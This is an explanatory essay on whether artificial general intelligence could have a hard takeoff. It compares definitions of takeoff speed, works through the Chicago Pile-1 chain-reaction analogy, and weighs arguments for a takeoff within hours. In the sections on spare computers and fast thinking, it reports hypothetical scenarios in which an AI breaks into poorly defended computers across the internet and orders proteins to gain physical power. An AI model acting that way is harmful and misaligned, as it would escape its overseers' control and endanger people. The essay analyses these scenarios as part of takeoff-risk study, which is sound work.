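# Whether artificial general intelligence could have a hard takeoff, and whether warning signs would come first

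## What a hard takeoff is and what has to be judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a capable human can. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about that level to far beyond it. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades, while a hard takeoff lasts hours, days or at most weeks. "Takeoff within hours" is the strictest version of a hard takeoff. People have argued about the possibility of a hard takeoff since the 1960s, and it has become a practical question now that the leading AI companies are trying to automate their own research.

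The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He opened the essay by claiming that man's survival depends on building such a machine early, although he added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

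Good's premises give a reason to expect a loop, but they don't specify whether one cycle would take an afternoon or a decade.

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Such loops can be too weak for anyone to notice. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the fourth chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of Google making its search product 10% faster. Google's own staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, so they save 0.05% of their time and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Bostrom expects the loop to be strong only after "crossover", the point beyond which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement.

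### Definitions of speed

The best-known claim of an extremely fast takeoff appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of blog posts, mostly from late 2008, by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky predicted a fast, local rise in capability ("AI go FOOM"). By fast he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The resulting AI, he predicted, would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly make technical advances that would take humans decades.

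Ten days later he loosened the time limit, writing that his core argument would still hold if a foom took two years instead of a week. He reasoned that a human week has no special meaning for a computer. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week, 10<sup>17</sup> in two years and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, which he regarded as a narrow range.

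Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the point from which to measure a takeoff. Hanson restated the claim as an AI that grows in roughly a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed that this meant sixty doublings of capability, which works out at one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky answered that he imagined some number of years of growth up to a critical point, and steep growth only after it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises Yudkowsky's view as a process that takes anywhere between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts measuring.

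Bostrom measures a takeoff from the arrival of human-level machine intelligence to the point when a machine becomes radically superintelligent. He calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. The categories leave a gap, since a takeoff of three weeks is neither fast nor moderate. Yudkowsky's two-year foom would count as moderate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, considers the categories close to common usage but finds the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred generally ambiguous.

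*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) tried to remove that ambiguity with a test that needs no measure of intelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be the most dramatic economic event in history. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody builds AGI itself. In his view, a slower takeoff also means faster progress, because weaker systems change the world sooner.

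The most recent definition concerns the pace of research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, which compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They mostly discuss acceleration from better software alone, without new chips. They concede that it is tricky to define precisely when an intelligence explosion has begun, and leave this to future work.

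### One course of events, several verdicts

Chan and colleagues, for example, calculate how fast AI software would improve if AI did all AI research, historical estimates of the returns to research continued to hold, and neither computing power nor data limited progress. The software's efficiency would double in 4.5 months, and each further doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

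Suppose a company follows this course with systems that start at about human level and are far beyond it by the end. Suppose also that the company uses them only for its own research during the 17 months, while the world economy grows at its normal rate, and that world output doubles in the year after it releases them.

| Definition | What it measures | Verdict on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's, in Hanson and Yudkowsky | Time until the AI is far smarter than anything else | Too slow for "weeks or hours", but within the two years he later allowed |
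| Bostrom's, in *Superintelligence 6* | Time from human level to radical superintelligence | Moderate |
| Christiano | Order of the doublings in world output | Fast, because no four-year doubling came first |
| Chan and colleagues | How far AI compresses the time that progress takes | An intelligence explosion by the end |

So the same 17 months count as fast by Christiano's test but are too long for a hard takeoff defined by elapsed time. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes more generally how technology can advance slowly while economic output grows fast, if AI makes up a small part of the economy until just before it becomes transformative.

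The opposite mismatch is also possible. If weaker AI systems had first spread through the economy and doubled world output over four years, Christiano's test would classify the takeoff as slow, even if the last step from human level to far beyond it took an afternoon. His test is useful for judging how much the world would have changed before the final step, but it puts no lower limit on how long that step takes.

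"Slow" can also mislead because it can describe a change that takes only a few years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, reports a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Many people would have called this a slow takeoff, but Davidson considers the label a misnomer.

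How long a takeoff seems to last also depends on when one starts counting. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, but the ninth takes only about two weeks. An observer who learned of the process at the ninth doubling could reasonably describe it as taking weeks.

### Three questions to keep apart

Much of the confusion over takeoff comes from treating three questions as one.

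- **Does improvement sustain itself?** Each advance has to help produce the next one strongly enough that progress keeps up without more human researchers or more computing power from outside.
- **How fast does it run by the clock?** This depends on the time needed to go once around the loop and on the gain from each round.
- **Can anyone see it coming?** There must be some event or measurement that makes a takeoff more probable, and people outside the project must learn of it early enough to act.

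Improvement can sustain itself without being fast enough for a hard takeoff. If each round of improvement doubles a system's capability, ten rounds multiply it about a thousandfold. That takes ten hours if a round takes an hour, ten days if a round takes a day, and two and a half years if a round takes three months. Improvement sustains itself in all three cases, but only the first two are hard takeoffs. Chan and colleagues likewise describe self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion, but do not call it sufficient.

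Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, nearly merged the two questions. He argued that once an AI works on its own design, improvement should either peter out quickly or accelerate explosively ("go foom"), and that it would proceed at a moderate pace only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate. One reader replied that the growth rate in Yudkowsky's illustrative compound-interest equation can take any value, with no line between fast and slow. This is true of that equation, but Yudkowsky also had stronger forms of feedback in mind.

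Even if the answer to the first question is no, a takeoff could still be fast. Yudkowsky's essay describes an AI that takes over or rents thousands of times more computers than it had before. Its ability could jump at once, although the event is not "particularly recursive" in itself.

Whether a takeoff would be visible is also a separate question from how fast it would be. Another reader of *Hard Takeoff* took the term to mean "foom without warning", but added that if the explosion has to wait until an AI can rewrite an AI textbook, people might get years or decades of warning. On that account, a takeoff could last hours and still surprise nobody. A slower takeoff could also go unseen. When Yudkowsky allowed for a foom of two years, Hanson answered that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two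 years may be difficult but is hardly unheard of. They were discussing the same speed and disagreed about whether outsiders would know. That depends largely on what developers disclose. Chan and colleagues note that companies first use the relevant systems internally, so substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it.

The answers matter because every defence takes time. If a takeoff lasted a year, a company could investigate an odd result, a regulator could demand a halt and governments could at least begin to negotiate. If it lasted a night, the only protections would be those already in place and working without human decisions. Chan and colleagues observe that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. Speed also reduces the experience on which people could base a response. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence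 Explosions* (2026) that larger jumps in capability from one model to the next remove society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

### How developers build a frontier model today

How long a round of improvement takes depends on how developers make AI systems. Developers build a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, in roughly four stages.

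**Experiments.** Researchers test changes to the model's design, training method or data. They usually try a change on small models first and extrapolate to the full size, because a full-size test costs too much. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how well this works, since small experiments may reveal little about what succeeds at the largest scale. A company's computing power limits how many experiments it can run, however many researchers it has.

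The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In **pre-training**, a program feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, makes it predict the next small piece, and adjusts the weights a little after each error. A training run uses many specialised chips and can currently take three months or more.

In **post-training**, developers train the model further so that it follows instructions and solves problems. They use examples of good answers, human ratings and, in fields such as mathematics and programming, tasks whose results a computer can check. The model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. Developers can repeat this stage on the same model without pre-training a new one.

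**Deployment.** After testing, the company runs many copies of the finished model, first for its own staff and later for customers. The copies can also work on the experiments for the next model, which starts the cycle again. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level in AI research at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

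New software can be used in further research almost as soon as it is ready, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction, so arguments for a very fast takeoff mostly concern software. Even so, a new model has to be pre-trained, unless post-training or some other shortcut makes that unnecessary.

This differs from the process Yudkowsky described in 2008, in which an AI rewrites its own source code and then runs the improved version. Each round could then be as short as the time needed to write and check the change. In current models, most of the ability is in the weights, which are produced by training and which nobody knows how to write by hand. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* raised this objection at the time, suggesting that a working AI's code would probably be small and already well optimised, and that the mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned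 coefficients that might be very hard to reorganise.

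## Checking the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction

Yudkowsky has long compared self-improving AI with the first nuclear reactor, which a team of physicists built in Chicago in 1942. The team added uranium a little at a time for weeks before one more small addition made the reaction self-sustaining. Yudkowsky thinks AI could cross a similar threshold, after which each improvement would lead to more than one further improvement. The physics supports some parts of this argument much better than others.

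### How a chain reaction grows

A uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. This is called fission, and it releases two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape the uranium, other materials absorb some, and the rest may hit and split more uranium atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. Macmillan Learning's *Nuclear Power*, a textbook chapter, calls k the reproduction factor.

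A generation is one trip around this loop, from a fission to the fissions that its neutrons cause. If 1,000 atoms split in one generation, then 1,000 × k split in the next, and 1,000 × k<sup>g</sup> split g generations later. After ten generations, about one atom splits if k is 0.5, and about a million split if k is 2. The number of neutrons decays exponentially if k is below 1 (subcritical), stays constant if k is 1 (critical) and grows exponentially if k is above 1 (supercritical), as Ionactive's *Criticality and delayed neutrons* explains.

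When k is close to 1, it takes many generations to see clearly whether a reaction is growing or dying out. Again starting from a thousand fissions, a reaction with k of 0.9994 falls to about 942 after 100 generations, while one with k of 1.0006 rises to about 1,062, and an observer might easily mistake one for the other. After 10,000 generations, they have reached about 2 and 400,000.

A few uranium atoms split spontaneously, so neutrons are always starting new chains in a pile of uranium. If each fission causes k more on average, and k is below 1, each chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − k) fissions. That is 10 fissions for k of 0.9, 100 for k of 0.99 and 1,000 for k of 0.999. If k increases but stays below 1, the fission rate therefore rises for a while and then settles at a higher level. While k is above 1, the rate keeps rising.

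### The run of Chicago Pile-1

Chicago Pile-1 stood in a court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. It had about 45,000 graphite blocks, many of them holding lumps of uranium or uranium oxide. The graphite slowed the neutrons down, which made them more likely to split uranium. Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, controlled the reaction. Any one strip was enough to hold k below 1, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the physicist Henry Smyth's official account of the atomic bomb project for the US government.

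Enrico Fermi, who led the work, had calculated that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers. His team finished the 57th on the night of 1 December 1942. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) retells what happened the next day. Fermi had the last control rod pulled out in steps. Each time, the neutron count rose and levelled off, as it should when k is below 1. Late in the morning an automatic safety rod crashed into the pile, which was still subcritical, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. At 3:25 p.m. he had the control rod pulled out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would not level off. The clicks of the counters merged into a roar, and the team had to keep changing the scale of the chart recorder. The neutron intensity was doubling about every two minutes.

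Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential* records that Fermi ordered the shutdown at 3:53, 28 minutes after telling his team to move the rod. If the radioactivity doubled every two minutes, it doubled fourteen times and rose about 16,000-fold, the figure given in If Anyone Builds It's *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*. That figure assumes steady doubling to the end, but *Chicago Pile 1*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, says the pile ran at about half a watt for roughly 4.5 minutes. If the intensity stayed flat for those minutes, the rise was closer to 3,400-fold.

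Half a watt is less than a small torch bulb uses, but if the pile's power had kept doubling every two minutes, it would have passed a megawatt 42 minutes later. Yudkowsky is therefore right that a self-sustaining reaction differs greatly from a slightly weaker one, even when it grows as slowly as this one did.

### Why the doubling took minutes

Yudkowsky gives k for this first critical reaction as 1.0006. At that value the reaction needs about 1,156 generations to double, because 1.0006<sup>1156</sup> is about 2. Calculating the doubling time in seconds also requires knowing how long a generation lasts.

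Most neutrons have an extremely short lifetime. Nuclear Power's *Reactor Dynamics*, a page on a reactor-physics website, gives a typical figure of about 0.0001 seconds for thermal reactors, the type that slows its neutrons down. The lifetime depends on the material that slows them, and a millisecond (0.001 seconds) is a reasonable assumption for a graphite pile. At a k of 1.0006, the reaction would double in about 1.2 seconds if each generation took a millisecond, and in about 0.12 seconds if each took 0.0001 seconds. Both are too fast for Fermi to have controlled the reaction by calling out instructions to a man holding a rod.

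He had minutes instead because of delayed neutrons. Most neutrons are prompt, meaning they leave the atom at the moment of fission, but a few come later from unstable fragments of the split atom. Yudkowsky (2008) explains the effect in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A hundred fissions release about 242 prompt neutrons and only 1.58 delayed ones, so about 0.65% are delayed. Yudkowsky says the delayed neutrons arrive after ten seconds on average, while Nuclear Power puts the delay at 13 seconds.

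With a 13-second delay, the average generation lasts 0.0065 × 13 seconds, or about 0.085 seconds, since the prompt neutrons add almost nothing. The delayed neutrons, about one in 150, therefore make the average generation several hundred times as long as the typical prompt lifetime. The doubling time becomes 1,156 × 0.085 seconds, or 98 seconds. *Reactor Period*, part of a US government training handbook, sets out the more exact formula that reactor engineers use, with separate terms for prompt and delayed neutrons. That formula gives about 90 seconds.

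Both results are somewhat shorter than the reported two minutes, possibly because k was slightly below 1.0006 during the run. Smyth's account gives 1.0006 as the value with every absorber out of the pile, but the last rod may still have been partly inside. A k of about 1.0005 would account for the two minutes.

Smyth also reports that with one rod a centimetre beyond the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to double, which implies a k of roughly 1.000004. The pile was self-sustaining in that position too, but the intensity rose slowly enough that anyone watching would have had hours to respond.

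A bomb's chain reaction does not depend on delayed neutrons. av8n's *Nuclear Reactions*, a physics reference page, puts a bomb's generation time at a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The table uses a round figure of ten nanoseconds and an assumed k of 2.

| Case | k | Generation time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, one rod 1 cm past critical | about 1.000004 | 0.085 seconds | about 4 hours |
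| Pile, all absorbers out | 1.0006 | 0.085 seconds | about 1.6 minutes |
| Same k, prompt neutrons living a millisecond | 1.0006 | 0.001 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Same k, prompt neutrons living a tenth of that | 1.0006 | 0.0001 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| Same k, generations as short as a bomb's | 1.0006 | 10 nanoseconds | 12 microseconds |
| Bomb | 2 | 10 nanoseconds | 10 nanoseconds |

In the four rows where k is 1.0006, the doubling time ranges from over a minute and a half to 12 millionths of a second, a factor of about eight million, although the reaction is equally far past the threshold in all four. In the bomb, the reaction goes through 81 doublings in less than a microsecond, and 81 doublings are enough to go from one fission to about as many as there are atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

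Delayed neutrons protect a reactor only until k exceeds 1 by about 0.65%. Beyond that, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, and the reactor is "prompt critical". At a k of 1.01, the doubling time is about a fiftieth of a second if prompt neutrons live 0.0001 seconds. *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), a US Department of Energy handbook, explains that neutrons do not behave dramatically differently once a reactor is prompt critical. The time scale changes because the reaction no longer has to wait for the delayed neutrons.

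### How Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison

One of the two lessons Yudkowsky's chapter draws from the pile is that self-improvements just below the threshold, which each trigger 0.9994 further improvements on average, are very different from those just above it, which each trigger 1.0006. The physicists had added uranium to the pile slowly and steadily, and Yudkowsky infers that an AI's intelligence could likewise shoot up even if its developers' progress had been smooth.

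The other lesson, Yudkowsky writes, is that people should not confuse the pace of AI research with the pace of an AI once it exists, just as they should not confuse the pace of physics research with the pace of a nuclear reaction. The physicists needed years to build a reactor, but events inside it ran on the time scale of nuclear interactions. He adds that transistors are much faster than human nerve cells. Later in the chapter, he sketches a scenario in which an AI past the critical point reaches superintelligence within weeks or less.

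In his November 2008 blog post, he is more cautious and calls the analogy "inexact". Physicists can calculate a smooth exponential rise because every fission is alike. Software improvements all differ, and nobody can apply the same one to the same line of code repeatedly. He suggests that one might still ignore these details and ask what an AI's average multiplication factor is.

In *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky used the pile to argue against Christiano's expectation that a slightly worse AI would come before a transformative one. To the question of whether there was an almost critical pile before the critical one, he answered, "Yes, one hour earlier." He meant that a predecessor can be nearly as good technically and still have hardly any of the effect. That is true of the pile, but the physicists' instruments could easily tell a pile with k of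 0.999 from one with k of 0.9, because the neutron level was a hundred times as high in the first.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeat the comparison on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* they answer "Probably." They accept that measured AI progress looks incremental. But k also moves smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, and individual neutrons don't change. They call the large change in outcome a "threshold effect" and note that feedback loops often cause such effects, so AI that builds smarter AI is one place to expect them.

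Yudkowsky and Soares draw their evidence that intelligence has thresholds from human evolution. Human brains are three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees but similar in structure, and they grew gradually, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know where AI's thresholds lie. AI might cross one through a somewhat larger model, better long-term memory or a design that nobody has invented yet. They also say that their main claim, that superintelligence would kill everyone, does not require a fast takeoff. They treat the possibility of a threshold mainly as a reason to act early.

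### What carries over to AI

The pile behaved very differently with 57 layers than with 56, so smooth progress can have abrupt results. A steady line on a graph of AI capability therefore cannot rule out a sudden change in how AI progress works.

But a counterexample shows only that something can happen. One reader of the 2008 post accepted the story as an example of a cycle that causes a sudden change, but did not see how it proved anything Hanson would have disputed. Another wrote that Yudkowsky had no mathematical or physical model that would let people put numbers on his prediction, so the story supported only the claim that such a takeoff was plausible. Both readers were right about the limits of the pile example. Fermi could measure k, whereas an AI researcher would first have to decide what counts as one improvement and which earlier improvement caused it.

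The evolutionary evidence does not fill this gap, because it suggests that a modest change to a brain can have a huge effect but doesn't show a loop with a multiplication factor. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky himself classes the rise of humans as a "cascade", in which one development led to a different one, and reserves "cycle" for repeated processes such as the chain reaction. The human example also took place over evolutionary time, so it is a poor guide to what could happen in a week.

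If AI has something like k, rapid progress would not be enough to show that k had passed 1. Human researchers supply new ideas from outside, much as spontaneous fission supplies new neutrons. As in the pile, a k of 0.9 would multiply the effect of their work by ten, and a k of 0.99 would multiply it by a hundred. Progress could therefore become very fast and still slow down as soon as the researchers stopped contributing.

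k also would not have to stay the same. It was nearly constant in Chicago because half a watt hardly changes a pile of several hundred tonnes. At high power, heat usually lowers k. Engineers use this effect in TRIGA research reactors. According to a training text from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the special fuel in these reactors lets operators make them prompt critical on purpose. The reactor gives off a short pulse of power, and the hot fuel then brings k back down by itself.

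Self-improvement could run down in a similar way. Suppose one improvement leads to 1.2 others on average, and this figure falls by 1% each round because the easy ideas are used up first. The number of improvements per round would grow for 19 rounds, to almost six times its starting level, and then shrink. If each improvement continued to lead to 1.2 others, the number per round would be 32 times its starting level after 19 rounds and would keep growing.

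The value of k could also rise. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an unknown effect pushing the pile's k from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the neutrons multiplied, faster than anyone could have thrown in emergency cadmium. An AI that became better at finding improvements might increase its own k in this way. The pile isn't evidence for either case, because it neither ran down nor sped up.

The pile's slow growth counts against Yudkowsky's use of the comparison. Collisions in the pile took a fraction of a millisecond, but the reaction took minutes to double, or hours when the control rod was only a centimetre past the critical position. Fermi had time to watch his dials, do sums on a slide rule and make an announcement. A feedback loop can be slow even when some of its steps are fast, because it has to wait for the slow ones. Transistors switch quickly, but an AI that needed a three-month training run for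 every round of improvement would still take at least three months per round. Ord's paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls generation time "a neglected parameter" in the study of intelligence explosions.

Prompt criticality is the nuclear event that best matches a takeoff within hours, and Yudkowsky's chapter uses the term for an AI that decides to improve itself at full speed. For the comparison to hold, the AI's quick improvements, such as changes to its own software, would have to sustain the process without help from the slow ones. A k above 1 would not be enough if it depended on the slow improvements.

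## Weighing the arguments for a takeoff within hours

Most arguments for a takeoff within hours go back to the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated again at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson wrote another post in 2014. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics of his scenario objected to the word "fast", while Hanson objected to the word "local". Hanson thought AI could speed up the whole economy enormously, but he doubted that one project could get far ahead of everyone else.

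There are at least seven separate arguments for a takeoff within hours, and someone who rejects one can still accept another. Most of the premises in these arguments are about whether AI could improve a great deal. Usually only one premise in each argument is about how long that would take, and the claim that it would take hours depends on that premise.

### Software that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky's main argument starts from how people solve problems. Evolution built the human brain, which people used to work out methods such as mathematics and experimental science. They used those methods to gain knowledge, and that knowledge to build things like bridges. But a better bridge doesn't give anyone a better brain, so human thinking has stayed roughly the same for ten thousand years while knowledge has grown. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he imagines asking an AI to write a better algorithm for storing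 and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, the AI can switch to the new one and work on the next problem with a better mind.

The argument has four premises:

1. An AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve the algorithms it thinks with.
2. Each improvement helps it find enough further improvements to keep the process going.
3. Each round is short, because it requires only thinking and a change to software.
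4. The improvements don't run out until the AI is far beyond human level.

If all four premises are true, the AI could go from about human level to far beyond it in hours or days. Only premise 3 is about time. Premises 2 and 4 are about whether improvement sustains itself, which depends on how quickly returns to research diminish.

Yudkowsky accepted that premise 2 was false for every self-improving program of his day. One example is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If running it on itself makes it 20% faster, it can then find a few more optimisations in the same time. A second pass might bring the total gain to 24% and a third to 24.8%, but the gain never exceeds 25%. His other example is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It used rules of thumb to solve problems and could also apply them to its own rules. It became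 champion of a war game about space fleets without having played a human before, but it soon stopped finding ways to improve itself. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of his posts from the debate, Yudkowsky concedes that most AIs would get stuck in this way, possibly for a billion years. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for cases that quickly fizzle out.

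In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) set out premise 3 more fully. He supposed that an AI could make large gains with computers it already had or could quickly rent or otherwise obtain, without building chip factories or waiting for anything else with a long, unavoidable delay. He also expected an AI to choose the improvements that would produce gains soonest. He pointed out that a gain of 0.1% in an hour is far better than a hundredfold gain in a year if the AI can keep using each gain to make the next.

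A gain of 0.1% an hour compounds to about 6,300-fold in a year, but the first doubling takes 29 days and ten doublings take more than nine months. A takeoff within hours therefore requires each round of self-improvement to be short and to produce a large gain. Yudkowsky did not claim to know how large the gains would be. He wrote that the time from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds". He thought slow AIs would hardly matter, because a faster project that started later would overtake them. That is a reason to expect the fastest available route to win, but it doesn't show that any route takes hours.

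Yudkowsky's point that a human week has no special significance for a computer is less persuasive because human time scales still constrain AI development. An AI's developers set the pace until the AI can take over their work, and even then it may have to wait for chips or training runs.

Hanson argued against premise 2 using the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build better ones still. In 1968, his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Hanson considered the project a near-perfect case of tools improving tools, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. According to Hanson, most tools require thousands of small insights from a large community of builders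 and users. He also said that rapid cycles of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three such cycles in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough. A mouse might make its users 10% better at some tasks, but it didn't design better mice. If every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, the result might have been very different. Yudkowsky had defined recursion as a change in the growth equation that makes the rate of improvement depend on the current level of ability. Hanson objected that a system either has this property or lacks it, so "not recursive enough" made little sense, and that it was an open question which AIs would have it. His criticism of the definition is fair, but Engelbart's failure is still weak evidence about an AI that does all its own research,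 because people did nearly all the thinking in Engelbart's laboratory.

Hanson's other objection is to premise 3. He observed that the earliest form of life eliminated all its rivals, while the first farmers and the first industrialists gained much smaller leads. He put this down mainly to information leaking more easily. If AI progress also depends on discoveries, parts and tools from thousands of other organisations, no single AI can improve much faster than the economy around it. As Yudkowsky describes Hanson's position, the world economy would then double every one to twelve months. That would be much faster than it has ever grown, but ten doublings would still take at least ten months.

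Yudkowsky replied that an AI could keep the whole loop inside one project and apply improvements to itself immediately, whereas nobody can install an improvement in a human brain. He also doubted that anyone could predict the speed of the next transition from a few past ones. Their disagreement is about how much an AI would need from outside, and premise 3 is plausible only if it would need very little.

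### Spare computers

One argument for a takeoff within hours is based on a hardware overhang, which is computing power already installed that a better algorithm could use at once. In this argument, the first capable AI would use only a small share of the world's computers, could rent or break into many more within minutes, and would become more capable roughly in proportion to its computing power. If so, its ability could jump almost immediately, even if it never improved its own design.

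Yudkowsky contrasted the brains of human ancestors, which grew about fivefold in five million years, with an AI that might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. But the five minutes is only the time it takes to get the computers. The argument also depends heavily on how much the AI gains from them, as Yudkowsky's own example shows.

In the example, an AI running on a thousand processors would need another fifty years to make the improvements it has planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. If ten thousand times the computing power made it work ten thousand times as fast, it would finish in about 44 hours. But Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with fairly crude methods might get only a tenfold speed-up from that much hardware, in which case it would need five years. The claim that a takeoff could happen within hours therefore depends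 on ability growing nearly in proportion to computing power.

Yudkowsky answered that every later improvement would also run on ten thousand times as much hardware and have a larger effect, so improvements that had been dying out might start to sustain themselves. That is possible, but the extra hardware would then only start the takeoff, and its speed would depend on the rounds of self-improvement that followed.

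The size of the overhang also depends on how much computing power AGI needs. In a comment during the debate, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. He called this a very rough estimate with no real numbers behind it. If he was right, an AI that escaped from one desktop would find a vast amount of spare capacity. An AI that already filled its developer's data centres would have much less to gain, because the whole world might not contain ten thousand times as many suitable chips. Today's leading companies build AI in large data centres, and computing power already limits their experiments. The argument is therefore strongest if somebody finds a far more efficient algorithm after the data centres are built.

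### Fast thinking and instant copies

Human nerve cells fire at most about a hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 could take two billion steps in that time, twenty million times as many. A computer may need a great many steps for a single thought, but even an AI that thought only a thousand times as fast as a person would do a year of thinking in under nine hours and a forty-year career's worth in about two weeks. Its developers could also copy it onto every suitable machine they had, whereas each new human expert needs decades of upbringing and training.

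If AI research consists mainly of thinking, and AI can think much faster than people and in many copies at once, decades of research could take days. The argument for a takeoff within hours depends on research being mostly thinking. If researchers spent even a tenth of their time waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinking could make their work at most ten times as fast.

Yudkowsky's argument relied less on speed than on better algorithms. He wrote that people who merely thought faster would not be superintelligent, and that the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest nerve cells. He was also doubtful about adding more minds, since four chimpanzees working together do not equal one human. A company that copies an AI researcher gets more researchers of the same ability, though they might well find a better design.

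The AI researcher François Chollet objected that intelligence depends on its environment. A brain relies on a society, its tools and its accumulated knowledge, so improving the brain alone may achieve little. In a response to Chollet's essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agreed that people who changed history usually had more than intelligence to help them. He cited William James Sidis, a child prodigy whose later life he called a rather sad story. But he disagreed with Chollet about the pace of science. He thinks progress has been accelerating because people use its results to make more progress. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He added that even simulated humans of average intelligence would speed up discovery if there were enough of them and they ran fast enough.

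Barak's reply is convincing as a defence of faster science. Chollet's point about single individuals also applies less to a million copies of an AI, which could share tools and findings much as a society does. But Barak's examples of feedback depend on laboratories and chip factories, which can't respond within hours. Yudkowsky's scenario has a similar delay, since his AI orders proteins from laboratories that need up to 72 hours to deliver them. He could answer that the AI orders proteins to gain power over the physical world, and that it needs only computers to become more intelligent. The objection would then hold only to the extent that experiments on computers are also slow.

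### A single decisive insight

Yudkowsky uses "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. The argument is that intelligence has an equivalent of calculus, that nobody has found it yet, and that it could be used on existing computers straight away. If so, years of slow research could end in a sudden jump. Yudkowsky especially expected a jump when an AI became able to do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

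Hanson did not believe such an insight existed. In a 2010 post included in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he compared minds to cities. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, and any group that could create the same value elsewhere would become immensely rich. Yet nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to suddenly make one city far better than the rest. A city works well because people have got a huge number of details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of a mind.

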